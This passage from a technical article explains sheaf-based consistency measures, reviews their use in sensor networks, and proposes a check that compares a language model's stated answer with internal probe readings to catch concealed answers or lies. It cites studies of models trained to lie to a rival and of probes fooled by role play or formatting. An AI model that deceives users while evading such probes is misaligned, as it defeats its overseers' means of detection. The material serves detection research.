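The radius does not show which readings are in conflict. The consistency filtration does, by raising the tolerated difference from zero and listing the largest groups of readings in which every comparison is within the tolerance. For the Canberra example, it looks like this:

| Tolerated difference | Largest groups that agree |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Each reading alone |
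| From 0.1 to just below 0.7 | The two probes together; the output alone |
| From 0.7 to just below 0.8 | The two probes; the late probe and the output |
| 0.8 or more | All three readings |

The groups can overlap. At 0.7, the late probe agrees with both of the other readings, but those two do not yet agree with each other. A clustering method that links each reading to its nearest neighbour would merge all three at 0.7, whereas the filtration does not group all three together until 0.8.

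The output remains alone from 0.1 to 0.7, a gap of 0.6. Joslyn and colleagues recommend looking for such gaps, because an unusually large step between two thresholds means that two groups of sensors are hard to reconcile. Comparing the groups before and after the step shows which two groups these are.

This pattern suits a check for concealed answers better than a large radius does. Readings of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 also have a radius of 0.8, but their filtration has no stage at which the probes agree and the output stands apart, because the late probe joins both of the others at 0.4. A simple score could take the smallest difference between the output and any probe, then subtract the largest difference among the probes. This gives 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for the original readings and 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for the evenly spread ones.

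A reading that the filtration isolates may still be correct. Joslyn and colleagues warn that the consistency radius cannot be used to decide which measurements to trust, and the same applies to the filtration. If the graph had one probe reading of 0.9 and two outputs of 0.1 from different wordings of the question, the filtration would isolate the probe. Which reading it isolates therefore depends partly on how many nodes of each kind the builder includes.

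### Distance from agreement

A natural way to interpret a disagreement score is to ask how much the readings would have to change before they all agreed. Robinson proves a lower limit. Let $\epsilon$ be the consistency radius in his convention, with values on the edges as well as the nodes, and suppose that no restriction map stretches distances by more than a factor of $K$. Then reaching any global section requires changing at least one value by at least

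$$\frac{\epsilon}{1 + K}.$$

To prove the bound, suppose that moving each value by at most $D$ gives a global section. Moving a node's reading by at most $D$ changes its converted form by at most $KD$, and the edge's own value moves by at most $D$, so the gap between them changes by at most $(1 + K)D$. On the worst edge, the gap falls from $\epsilon$ to zero, so $\epsilon$ is at most $(1 + K)D$.

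In the Canberra example, $\epsilon$ is 0.4 and $K$ is 1, so at least one value must change by at least 0.2. The smallest possible change is actually 0.4, achieved by setting every reading to 0.5, which moves the highest and lowest readings by 0.4 each. For the largest pairwise difference $d$, the same argument involves two node readings and gives a lower bound of $d/(2K)$. Here that is 0.8/2 = 0.4, which equals the smallest possible change.

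These are only lower limits, so a small radius does not show that the readings are close to agreement. Suppose probes at nine successive points in a network give readings that fall from 0.9 to 0.1 in steps of 0.1, and the graph compares only neighbours. The radius is 0.1 and the energy is 0.08, although the first and last probes contradict each other. Adding an edge between them would raise the radius to 0.8.

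The Laplacian provides a limit in the other direction. The squared Euclidean distance from the readings to the nearest global section is at most the energy divided by $\lambda$, the Laplacian's smallest positive eigenvalue. On the triangle, $\lambda$ is 3, so the limit is 1.14/3 = 0.38, which is exactly the sum of squared deviations from the mean. On the chain of nine probes, $\lambda$ is about 0.12, so the limit is 0.08/0.12, or about 0.66, and the true value is 0.60. The chain is therefore farther from agreement than the triangle, even though its energy is much lower.

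The gap widens as graphs grow. Ayzenberg and colleagues give the formula $\lambda = 2 - 2\cos(2\pi/n)$ for a ring of $n$ nodes with identity maps, which falls from 3 for three nodes to about 0.004 for a hundred. Anyone who compares only neighbouring layers of a deep network should report $\lambda$ along with the energy, or add some edges that skip layers.

### Sensitivity to small errors

Probes are noisy and the restriction maps must be estimated, so it matters whether small errors can greatly change the score. In the 2020 paper, Robinson proves that the consistency radius of a finite sheaf varies continuously with the readings and the maps together, so sufficiently small errors in them change the radius only slightly.

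With identity maps, if no reading moves by more than 0.05, the difference between any two readings changes by at most 0.1. For example, if the three readings become 0.85, 0.8 and 0.15, the radius falls from 0.8 to 0.7, and the output is still isolated, now at tolerances between 0.05 and 0.65.

Robinson proves a similar result for the filtration. He compares two filtrations by their interleaving distance, which is roughly how far one must shift the tolerance for the groups in each filtration to fit inside the groups in the other. Small changes in the readings or the maps lead to a small interleaving distance. In the example, the shift needed is 0.1, because all three readings first form one group at a tolerance of 0.8 before the change and 0.7 after it.

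Small errors can still cause practical problems despite the theorems. A restriction map that multiplies its input by 10 turns an error of 0.05 into an error of 0.5, so the factor $K$ affects how much noise is amplified as well as Robinson's lower limit. A yes/no alarm is also less stable than the score it is based on. With a cut-off of 0.75, the original readings would set off the alarm but the slightly altered ones would not. A cautious builder would repeat the check with small errors added to the readings and the maps, and count how often the decision changes.

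### What cohomology measures

Papers that apply sheaves to AI often discuss cohomology, in particular a space called $H^1$. Cohomology is a property of the stalks and maps, so one can compute it before taking any readings. Robinson's slides describe it as a tool for studying models "in the absence of data". It therefore cannot show whether 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 conflict, and it is a common mistake to conclude that data are in conflict whenever $H^1$ is nonzero.

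On a graph, there are two cohomology spaces. $H^0$ contains the assignments that $\delta$ sends to zero, which are the global sections. $H^1$ describes the edge data that no assignment can produce. More exactly, it is the space of all possible edge data after treating two sets of edge data as equivalent if they differ by some $\delta x$. If the node stalks have $N$ dimensions in total and the edge stalks have $M$, then

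$$\dim H^0 = N - \operatorname{rank} \delta, \qquad \dim H^1 = M - \operatorname{rank} \delta.$$

For the triangle with identity maps, $N$ and $M$ are both 3. The rank of $\delta$ is 2 because one of the three comparisons is redundant. If the middle probe equals the late probe and the late probe equals the output, the middle probe must equal the output. Both spaces therefore have dimension 1. The readings can agree perfectly even though $H^1$ is nonzero, for example when all three are 0.9. Ayzenberg and colleagues explain $H^1$ in this case as a record of redundant equations around the loop. With ten readings and all 45 pairs compared by identity maps, $\delta$ has rank 9 and $H^1$ has dimension 36, although nothing is wrong with the check.

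Now flip the sign of one restriction map, the one that the output uses in its comparison with the middle probe. With 0.5 subtracted from each reading as before, so that zero means undecided, agreement requires

$$x_{\text{middle}} = x_{\text{late}}, \qquad x_{\text{late}} = x_{\text{output}}, \qquad x_{\text{middle}} = -x_{\text{output}}.$$

The first two equations make all three readings equal, and the third makes each reading equal to its own negative, so all three must be zero. None of the equations is redundant, so $\delta$ has rank 3 and both $H^0$ and $H^1$ have dimension 0. Ayzenberg and colleagues call this a Möbius sheaf, after the strip of paper with a half twist. Although $H^1$ is now zero, any set of readings conflicts unless all of them are undecided. A model that gave every statement a probability of 0.5 would therefore pass this check. Contrast-consistent search needed a second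 term in its loss to rule out the same solution.

$H^1$ cannot detect a conflict between node readings because the edge differences calculated from those readings are $\delta x$, and every $\delta x$ is equivalent to zero in $H^1$. On the first triangle, the changes are −0.1 from the middle probe to the late probe, −0.7 from the late probe to the output, and +0.8 from the output back to the middle probe. They add up to zero, as they would for any three readings, however much those readings disagreed.

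$H^1$ matters when the edge data are collected separately from the sources' readings. Suppose human judges compare two sources at a time and estimate how much more confident one is than the other, without rating any source on its own. Their estimates around the loop are −0.1, −0.7 and +0.5, which add up to −0.3. Differences between three readings must add up to zero around the loop, so no three readings could have produced these estimates. On this triangle, $H^1$ has one dimension because a single number, the sum around the loop, fully describes any inconsistency of this kind. The nonzero dimension means only that such an inconsistency is possible, while the sum of −0.3 shows that these estimates contain one.

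One can also split the measurements into a part that some set of readings could explain and a part that no set could. Spreading the −0.3 evenly over the edges gives the unexplained part, −0.1 on each. The rest is 0, −0.6 and +0.6, which fits two equal probes and an output 0.6 below them. *Local verification cannot detect non-transportability* (2026) uses a more general version of this split to study AI agents that carry conclusions from one context to another. In its version, some sets of three contexts overlap, which allows a three-way check, and the measured differences split into three parts. The first part comes from constant offsets at the nodes, and recalibration removes it. The three-way checks detect the second. The third passes every three-way check but still makes the result depend on the route through the network.

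$H^1$ can be nonzero even without a loop. *Topological Sheaves of Irreducibility* (2026), which models tasks shared between agents, gives an example with two nodes and one edge. The edge's stalk holds two numbers. Both nodes' restriction maps fill in the first and set the second to zero, so $H^1$ has dimension 1. The second number could represent something that neither agent can supply alone.

Robinson gives a similar example with two cameras whose views overlap in two separate places. Each camera reports a single probability that an object is somewhere in the overlap, without distinguishing between the two places. $H^1$ has dimension 1 because the processing discards a distinction that the comparison could have recorded. Probes that reduce thousands of numbers to one probability also discard information, and cohomology could in principle reveal this kind of design problem if the edges could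 represent the missing detail.

Recent papers differ in how much they infer from these dimensions. *Capability Sheaves for Compositional Agent-Harness Repair* (2026), which concerns the software around AI agents, reports edge data with 233 dimensions and a coboundary of rank 173, so $H^1$ has dimension 60. It states that such figures describe the representation and do not show how common failures are. *Cohomological Obstructions to Global Counterfactuals* (2026), by contrast, defines a causal system as obstructed if its $H^1$ is nonzero at equilibrium. This is a legitimate definition of a property of the model, but a nonzero $H^1$ does not show that the data conflict, because the triangle with identity maps has a nonzero $H^1$ even when all three readings are the same.

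$H^0$ is more useful for someone building a check. *Relative Obstructions and Spectral Diagnostics for Sheaves on Cell Complexes* (2026) points out that the zero assignment is always a global section when the stalks are vector spaces, so the check should test whether a nonzero one exists. For this reason, *PAGR* (2026), a proposal for retrieving documents for language models, uses the dimension of $H^0$ as its main diagnostic. If $H^0$ is zero, no nonzero set of readings can satisfy all the restriction maps, and the builder can find this out before running the model.

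But the exact test is too brittle for maps estimated from data. According to Robinson's slides, cohomology does not tolerate noise. In the triangle, if the map with the flipped sign should have been 1 but calibration gives 0.99, each reading must equal 0.99 times itself after going around the loop. Zero is again the only solution, and both dimensions fall from 1 to 0. The table compares the three versions of the triangle. The energies are for readings of 0.9 from all three sources and for the original readings, with 0.5 subtracted from each.

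| The one map that varies | dim $H^0$ | dim $H^1$ | Smallest eigenvalue of $L$ | Energy for 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | Energy for 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (identity) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 1.13 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Cohomology does not distinguish the map with a 1% error from the one with the wrong sign. The 1% error barely changes the energies, while the wrong sign changes them so much that three matching readings score worse than the original conflict. The smallest eigenvalue of $L$ also distinguishes the two errors. It is the lowest energy of any set of readings whose squares add up to 1, so a value near zero means that decided readings can still nearly agree. When the maps are estimated, this eigenvalue is therefore more useful than checking whether $H^0$ is exactly zero.

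## Results of sheaf measures in sensor networks

Researchers have tried the consistency radius and the consistency filtration on a simulated search for a crashed airliner, a field study of black bears and a simulated network of air-quality sensors. Only the bear study applied them to real measurements. In all three, the measures helped locate disagreements between sensors. There is much less evidence that they improve estimates of a position or a pollution level, and some of the published figures contain errors.

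### A simulated search for an airliner

Robinson took the path of a real Lufthansa flight, placed an imaginary crash near Nova Scotia and simulated reports from five sources. The flight plan and air traffic control each give the aircraft's last known position, and air traffic control also gives its velocity. Two radio receivers, one in upstate New York and one in Washington, D.C., report the time of an emergency signal and the compass direction it came from. A satellite image gives the position of possible wreckage. A field office keeps its own figures for position, velocity and time, and estimates the crash site by assuming that the aircraft held its speed and heading from the last known position until the signal.

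The sheaf compares the office's figures with each source. An optimization program then searches for the nearest global section, a step engineers call fusion. Robinson withheld the true crash site from the program and used it afterwards to score the estimates.

Case 1 has only small random errors. Case 2 adds a 2° bias to the Washington receiver. Case 3 keeps that bias and replaces the aircraft's last known velocity with the one in the flight plan. Robinson reports that fusion reduced the error in every case, by a factor of eight in case 1.

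The coordinates printed in the same 2016 paper are inconsistent with these distances. In case 1, the fused estimate is 0.015° of latitude and 0.53° of longitude from the true site. The paper gives the error as 2.01 km, but 0.53° of longitude is more than 42 km at that latitude. All nine published distances are proportional to the difference in latitude, which suggests that the program omitted longitude. The table compares the published distances with distances calculated from the printed coordinates. The radius in each case comes from the gap between the field office's estimate and the satellite's position.

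| Distance in km | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency radius, published | 15.7 | 11.6 | 152 |
| The same gap, from coordinates | 35 | 32 | 241 |
| Error before fusion, published | 16.1 | 17.3 | 193 |
| Error before fusion, from coordinates | 32 | 35 | 169 |
| Error after fusion, published | 2.01 | 8.38 | 74.4 |
| Error after fusion, from coordinates | 43 | 66 | 515 |

On the recalculated figures, fusion made the estimate worse every time. In case 3, it put the crash on land near the New Hampshire–Maine border. It also moved the aircraft's last known position about 420 km west, although three sources had agreed on that position to within 3 km. A program that ignored longitude when measuring distance would have barely penalized such a solution. The simulation therefore does not support the claim that sheaf-based fusion improves accuracy, though a corrected version might.

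The radius seems to work as an alarm for gross errors. In case 3 it was about seven times as large as in case 1, even on the recalculated figures.

Case 2 shows how the radius can fail to reflect a fault. The Washington receiver had become less accurate, yet the radius was slightly lower than in case 1. The largest gap in the sheaf was still between the field office and the satellite, and that comparison doesn't use the receiver's bearing. Robinson found the fault by looking at each comparison separately. The unusually large errors all involved the Washington receiver, so identifying it required no prior knowledge of the bias.

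Part of the reason is that the radius doesn't distinguish between kilometres, degrees and hours, so an error of 2° counts as 2 and a gap of 11.6 km counts as 11.6. But the Washington receiver was about 1,190 km from the crash site, and at that distance a 2° error shifts the line of sight by about 42 km. If the sheaf had converted bearing errors into kilometres, the biased receiver would probably have determined the radius.

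The same problem would arise in a language model if a check compared probabilities on some edges and logit margins on others. A difference of 3 between two margins may be routine, while a difference of 0.8 between two probabilities is serious. Dividing each disagreement by its usual size on that edge would make the two comparable.

### Tracking black bears in Asheville

For a field study published in 2020, Joslyn and colleagues hid six GPS collars in trees around Asheville, North Carolina, and fitted others to three wild female bears. In twelve two-hour sessions, six with hidden collars and six with bears, researchers drove around tracking one collar at a time and stopped every five to seven minutes to take readings.

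Four sources supplied data to the sheaf. The bear's collar recorded its position every 15 minutes. A GPS unit in the vehicle recorded the researcher's position about every ten seconds. At each stop, the researcher wrote down an address or landmark, which software converted into coordinates. The researcher also used a handheld radio receiver, which gave the researcher's position, a compass bearing to the collar and a rough distance. The sheaf therefore had three sources for the researcher's position and two for the bear's.

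The study measures disagreement by the standard deviation of the readings, which for two readings is half the distance between them. The researchers worked through one set of readings in detail. As the tolerance rises, the sources come into agreement in this order:

| Tolerance (m) | Sources that now agree |
|---|---|
| 9.48 | Vehicle GPS and receiver, on the researcher's position |
| 15.9 | Written address and receiver, on the researcher's position |
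| 18.42 | All three together, on the researcher's position |
| 20.35 | Written address and vehicle GPS, on the researcher's position |
| 464.5 | Receiver and collar, on the bear's position |

The radius jumps from 20.35 m to 464.5 m because the receiver and the collar give positions for the bear that are 929 m apart. The sources agree closely about the researcher, so the conflict is about the bear.

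Some of that distance comes from a mistake in the restriction map. The 2019 preprint by Joslyn and colleagues includes the raw readings, and the figure of 464.5 m matches a stop where the researcher recorded a bearing of 40° and a distance of 1,500 m. Compass bearings run clockwise from north, so the bear should be 964 m east and 1,149 m north of the researcher. The preprint's formula treats the bearing as an angle measured anticlockwise from east, which swaps the two numbers. With the correct conversion, the receiver and the collar are 782 m apart and the radius is 391 m.

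The mistake matters more at other stops. Correcting the conversion reduces the average distance between the receiver's and the collar's positions, over the 13 stops the preprint lists for this bear, from about 830 m to about 385 m. More than half of the apparent disagreement between the two instruments was therefore due to the conversion error. The filtration still identifies the right edge in the worked example.

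Timing caused another false conflict. Fifteen minutes into the same session, the vehicle's GPS and the handheld receiver put the researcher in two places about 1.7 km apart. The sheaf uses the latest reading from each source, and the vehicle had driven on since the researcher last used the receiver, so both readings could have been accurate when they were taken.

The team also analysed the data with a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that predicts the next position, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to sources assumed to be more accurate. The filter estimated a typical error of 664 m for the radio fix on this bear and 16 m for its collar. Joslyn and colleagues conclude that the filter and the sheaf method broadly agree, since both identify the radio fix as the main source of error.

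That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The preprint's combined data table already contains the swapped coordinates, so the same mistake probably affected the filter. Some of the filter's other estimates are also hard to believe, such as a typical error of 3 cm for the receiver's GPS position. The preprint also doesn't report either method's error against a known location, although the collars hidden in trees could have provided one.

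The filter estimates positions, with a margin of error, and each source's accuracy. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that the bear and the researcher move at random between readings. The sheaf needs neither assumption and shows directly which groups of sources agree at a given moment. But it doesn't model movement, so it can't use a sensor's earlier readings to judge whether the latest one is plausible.

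The researchers warn that the radius cannot show which sensor to trust, and here a spread of 464.5 m fits a bad radio fix or a bad collar equally well. The evidence against the radio was that the conflict shrank as the researchers approached the bear, which one would expect if radio fixes are less accurate from farther away. With the corrected conversion, the gap still falls from 937 m at the first stop to 136 m at the last. A language model check would also need outside evidence, such as answers already known to be correct, to decide whether a probe or the stated answer was wrong.

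### Air quality and moving targets

*Sheaf-Theoretic Self-Filtering Network of Low-Cost Sensors for Local Air Quality Monitoring* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheap roadside device with a dust sensor and a camera. The dust sensor measures PM2.5, the concentration of particles up to 2.5 micrometres across. Software counts the motorbikes and cars in the video and estimates how much PM2.5 they emit. The proposed network has two dust sensors and two cameras, and its sheaf converts all their readings into PM2.5 concentrations before comparing them.

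The conversion from traffic to pollution is much less certain than the geometry in the other two studies. It multiplies the number of vehicles by a standard emission per kilometre and the length of the street. It then assumes that the particles spread evenly through a cube whose sides are as long as the street, so halving the assumed street length quadruples the estimated concentration. The software also adds pollution from other sources, copied from the same hour on the previous day, and estimates how long traffic fumes take to reach the sensor.

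The team built the device but tested the fusion method only on simulated signals. The true pollution level followed a smooth wave between 100 and 200 for 48 hours, and the team added a different amount of random noise to each of the four sources. At every update, the program calculated the spread for each group of sources, discarded the groups whose spread was more than half a standard deviation above the mean, and averaged the rest.

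The peer-reviewed version, *Harnessing Sheaf Theory for Enhanced Air Quality Monitoring* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2023), adds a Kalman filter for comparison. It reports these average errors, as percentages of the true level:

| Source or method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Better dust sensor alone | 2.83% |
| Other dust sensor alone | 8.25% |
| Better camera alone | 11.74% |
| Other camera alone | 16.93% |
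| Plain average of all four | 5.92% |
| Sheaf average with cut-off | 5.18% |
| Kalman filter | 22.81% |

The sheaf method reduced the error of plain averaging by about an eighth, but the better dust sensor alone was much more accurate than either method. A user might not know in advance which sensor is best. If the noise levels are known, though, weighting each source by its accuracy would reduce the error to about 2.6%, assuming the errors are independent.

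The Kalman filter did worse than each source did alone. A well-tuned filter can give the most weight to the most accurate sensor, so this result probably reflects poor settings and is weak evidence of how the two methods compare.

When the sources disagreed most, plain averaging and the sheaf average without its cut-off both had an error of 11.03%. Adding the cut-off reduced the sheaf average's error to 8.05%, so the whole improvement came from discarding readings that disagreed with the others. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest readings before averaging, does something similar and would have been a fairer baseline. The equivalent test in a language model is to compare the sheaf with a simple outlier rule on the same readings.

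Henrich, Robinson and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic sensor fusion using local topology*, report that sheaf-based fusion is practical to compute and outperforms state-of-the-art methods. The abstract does not name those methods or give the size of the improvement. A survey by Vakil (2021) lists what may be the same work, a sheaf-based method for detecting targets by combining video with passive radio (receivers that pick up signals without sending any). Both suggest that engineers have applied sheaves to harder tracking problems than the bear example, but without figures they add little to the case for using a sheaf score.

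### Which conditions a language model meets

Physics or geometry largely determined the restriction maps in these studies, which is the clearest of several advantages that a language model may not share. A compass bearing and a distance fix a position, so a reader can find the mistake in the bear study by hand from the printed data. In a language model, the maps are similarly determined for logically linked answers, but not for probes at different layers.

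A field team can also test its instruments by hanging a collar in a tree at a known location. The closest equivalent for language models is a model researchers have trained to keep a known secret, as in the study by Cooney and colleagues. Such a model may differ from one that learned to conceal something without anyone intending it.

All the sensors in each study also measured the same external reality. The bear was in one place, so if two instruments gave different locations for it at the same moment, at least one was wrong. A language model meets this condition only in part, because a probe reads the network partway through a calculation that later layers may properly revise. Similarly, the handheld receiver and the vehicle's GPS disagreed because one reading was older than the other.

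The sources also need to fail separately. In the airliner simulation, the bias affected only one receiver, so the remaining sources could expose it. The bear's collar and the radio receiver also worked in different ways, and nothing in either favoured misleading readings. A language model meets this condition for some errors. In the small model that always answered "yes", for example, the misplaced cut-off left the earlier hidden states intact. The model does not meet the condition when a false fact from an early layer carries through to the output.

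The networks were also small. The bear and air-quality studies each had four sources, and the airliner search had five plus the field office, so a person could inspect every important comparison. A check on a language model can be this small if the builder compares only a few parts. Two probes and the stated answer produce three pairwise comparisons, while probes at all 28 layers of a model like the one in the clinical study would produce 378. The smaller check is much easier to understand, but it can miss a conflict at any layer without a probe.

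## Building and calibrating the check for a language model

Building a sheaf check for a language model requires choosing the nodes, edges and restriction maps, fitting the maps to data, setting a threshold for raising an alarm, and testing the check on conflicts not used in the fitting. The procedure described here combines ideas from research on probes, anomaly detection and sheaves. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, so the procedure is a design for an experiment.

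### Nodes

A node can hold either a probe's reading or an entire hidden state. Probe readings are easy to interpret, and two or three of them are enough for a small sheaf. However, training the probes takes labelled statements, and the check cannot be better than its probes.

A check on hidden states needs no labels, but each layer is meant to change the hidden state. If the check compares neighbouring layers with identity maps, the difference it measures is exactly what the later layer added, $h_\ell - h_{\ell-1} = a_\ell + p_\ell$. The disagreement energy is then the total squared size of the layers' contributions, which could easily be higher for an honest answer than for a lie. Hidden states are better suited to comparing two wordings of a question at the same layer, where much of the content should match. Probe readings seem the better place to start for finding concealed answers.

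Several probes can still make the same mistake. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight existing probes on three sets of examples in which the truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it. Every probe failed on at least one set. In one set, the model had to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. A probe that had learned to detect instruction-following instead of truth would rate the wrong answer as more truthful. Two such probes at different layers would agree, and a sheaf-based measure would show them as consistent. Training the probes on different kinds of statement should make this less likely.

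The choice of layer also matters because some probes follow the model's output, and a probe that always matches the stated answer can't detect a conflict with it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". Probes trained on the Alice prompts usually still predicted the right answer on the Bob prompts, especially in the middle layers. At later layers, they sometimes predicted the model's wrong answer instead.

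Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer whose probe has at least 95% of the best probe's advantage over guessing. If the best probe has an AUROC of 0.96, its advantage over guessing (0.5) is 0.46, so the rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.937. Adding a second probe near the end of the network would help show where the evidence and the answer diverge.

### Edges

Connecting each layer only to the next follows the order in which the network computes, but it can miss gradual change, as in the chain of nine probes. The problem grows with depth. Suppose a model has a probe at each of its 32 layers, and the readings fall evenly from 0.9 to 0.1. Each of the 31 steps is only about 0.026, and the disagreement energy is 0.02. A single edge from the first probe to the last would give 0.64.

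Noise makes the problem worse. If each probe has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the errors add about 0.16 to the total energy of the 31 short edges, almost eight times as much as the drift does. They add only 0.005 to the energy of the direct edge.

With two or three probes, the simplest solution is to compare every pair of nodes. With more, a builder could connect each probe to the output and add a few edges between probes at distant layers. Each edge to the output tests whether the evidence matches the answer, which is what the user cares about. The edges between probes help distinguish a conflict with the output from a single bad reading.

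The builder should choose the graph before seeing any results. In *Sheaf-Laplacian Obstruction and Projection Hardness*, Sloboda (2026) requires this when comparing representations of different kinds of data, such as text and images, because energies computed on different graphs are not comparable. Sloboda also recommends repeating the analysis with other reasonable graphs. If an answer looks conflicted on only one of them, the choice of edges may be the cause.

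### Maps

Logic determines the restriction maps for reworded and negated questions. The identity map is a sensible default for two probes that both output the probability that a statement is true. A builder who expects one probe to be systematically more confident than the other can instead fit just a scale and an offset.

Maps between hidden states are much harder to fit safely. Suppose a builder has 200 independent examples and wants a linear map that predicts a late hidden state from an early one, where each state has 4,096 numbers. For each number it predicts, the map has 4,096 adjustable weights and only 200 equations to satisfy, so it can fit all 200 examples exactly. It could fit them just as well if the late states were shuffled among the examples or replaced with random numbers. Zero disagreement on the fitting data is therefore no evidence that the hidden states are consistent.

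One way to limit this is to first compress each hidden state to, say, 20 numbers, which leaves 20 weights to fit from the same 200 equations. Sloboda proposes rescaling the data to a common variance and then trying increasingly flexible families of maps, starting with rotations and moving on to matrices of limited rank and size. More flexible families need more examples before their performance carries over to new data, so it makes sense to stop at the simplest family that works on held-out agreeing cases.

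Fitting both maps on an edge at once can set them both to zero, which makes every pair of readings agree. Fixing one map in advance, for example as the identity, prevents this.

The maps can also come from the model itself. *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency* (2025) uses linear approximations to the model's own components. This avoids fitting but changes what the score means. A map that exactly reproduced the model's computation would turn each early state into the late state that followed, so the disagreement would be zero for every answer, including deliberate lies.

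### Correcting a biased output

Adding a single constant to a model's logit margins can change whether the check finds a conflict. Suppose the margin for the Canberra question is −0.5. The usual formula, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$, converts this to a probability of 0.38 for "yes", while a probe gives 0.90, so the two appear to conflict substantially. If the model's margins are typically 2.5 too low on questions with known answers, adding 2.5 raises this margin to 2 and the probability to 0.88. The check then finds almost no conflict with the probe, although the model still told the user "No".

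Whether to apply the correction depends on what the check is for. The corrected margin shows whether the evidence reached the output. The stated answer shows whether it reached the user. Using both as nodes avoids having to choose, with the stated answer recorded as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

| Situation | Probe | Corrected margin, as a probability | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced cut-off | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0 |
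| Evidence missing from the output scores | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

The two cases have similar consistency radii, but the consistency filtration distinguishes them. In the first, the probe and the margin agree at a tolerance of 0.02, and the stated answer differs from both. In the second, the margin agrees with the stated answer, and the probe differs from both. The map for the stated answer should be fixed rather than fitted, because a fitted offset could hide the contradiction the user experiences.

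The correction needs little data but has to match the prompt. Villuri and colleagues found that subtracting the median margin worked as well as fitting the cut-off to labelled answers when half of the correct answers were "yes". A correction fitted on one wording of the prompt gave 77–83% accuracy on wordings with a similar bias, but only 63–75% on wordings with a very different bias.

### Fitting on cases that agree

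To fit the maps, a builder needs questions with known answers that the model answers correctly and where the probes support its answer. These cases show how the readings relate when nothing is wrong. Including cases where the probes and the output conflict would distort the maps. If many examples pair a probe reading of 0.9 with an output of 0.1, an ordinary regression will learn to map 0.9 to 0.1.

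Mallen and colleagues used a similar approach without a sheaf. They combined the readings from probes at every layer into one vector $x$ and calculated the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these vectors on easy questions from Alice's prompts. They then scored new answers by their Mahalanobis distance,

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)},$$

which measures how unusual a set of readings is, taking into account how the readings normally vary together. For the best kinds of probe, this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

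The disagreement energy, $x^\top L x$, is also a quadratic function of the readings, but the builder's edges and maps determine $L$, while the matrix in the Mahalanobis distance is estimated from the data. For 28 probes, $\Sigma$ has 406 separate entries to estimate. A sheaf with three edges and a fitted scale and offset on each has six parameters, so it should need fewer examples if its structure is right. The sheaf check also does not flag readings that are unusual but agree with each other, which the Mahalanobis distance may flag.

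Training the probes only on agreeing cases is risky. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, set up a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the value the model should report are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. Jayabahu used rewards to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model until it lied to the rival every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true value as the label, scored 1.000.

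In a sheaf, the first probe's output would match nearly all the lies, so the check would find nothing. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from including the rival. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have been reading a retained copy of it. Training on truthful cases doesn't always fail this badly. The best probe that Mallen and colleagues trained only on Alice's prompts recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts.

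Testing a probe on additional honest cases will not show which kind it is. For one version of the prompt, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on that version with one trained on a different version and not retrained. Both were perfectly accurate on new ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986.

A careful builder would train the probes on both honest answers and instructed lies, using the truth as the label, and then freeze them. The builder would fit the maps only on cases where the model's parts agree. Training the probes, fitting the maps, setting the threshold and running the final test each need a separate set of questions, and all wordings of a question should stay in the same set.

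### Harmless causes of a high score

A reply can contradict a model's internal evidence without misleading anyone, as in role play. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a standard deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. A check for a storytelling app would need to avoid flagging such fiction, though this might not be necessary for a medical assistant.

Probes also vary in how they react to role play. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 replies from three models, half of them written in character as people who reject established facts, such as flat-earthers. Many probes failed to identify the falsehoods. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), researchers replayed role-play conversations to a model, including one about the spiritual power of chakras. Internal measures of factuality stayed roughly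 the same for general questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's subject. Role play can therefore cause a false alarm if the probe tracks the facts, or hide a falsehood if it tracks the character's beliefs.

Whoever builds the check has to decide what counts as a conflict. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if the statement suits the character the model is playing. They include these in-character statements because the user sees the same false content either way.

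Quotations and reports of other people's beliefs cause a similar problem. A model that translates "The Earth is flat" into French has to write a false sentence. The statement "Medieval physicians blamed illness on an imbalance of humours" is true, but the belief it describes is false. A probe that reads the last few words might respond to the belief rather than the statement. It may help to turn the reply's main claim into a separate yes/no question and take every reading from that question.

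Reasoning models also revise their answers as they write. A model might first give Sydney as Australia's capital, then correct this to Canberra. A probe reading from before the correction will conflict with the final answer, just as an outdated radio reading conflicted with the vehicle's GPS in the bear study. Taking all the readings after the reasoning has finished avoids this, but loses any evidence that was present only earlier. The data for setting the threshold should include examples of all these harmless cases.

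### Setting the threshold

The builder should first divide each difference by its usual size on that edge, measured on ordinary answers, as with the mixed units in the airliner search. A probe reading of 0.7 and a stated answer of "yes" (counted as 1) differ by 0.3 without being in conflict, but a difference of 0.3 between two good probes may be unusual. The builder can then combine the rescaled differences into an energy, a radius, or a score for how much the output differs from the probes.

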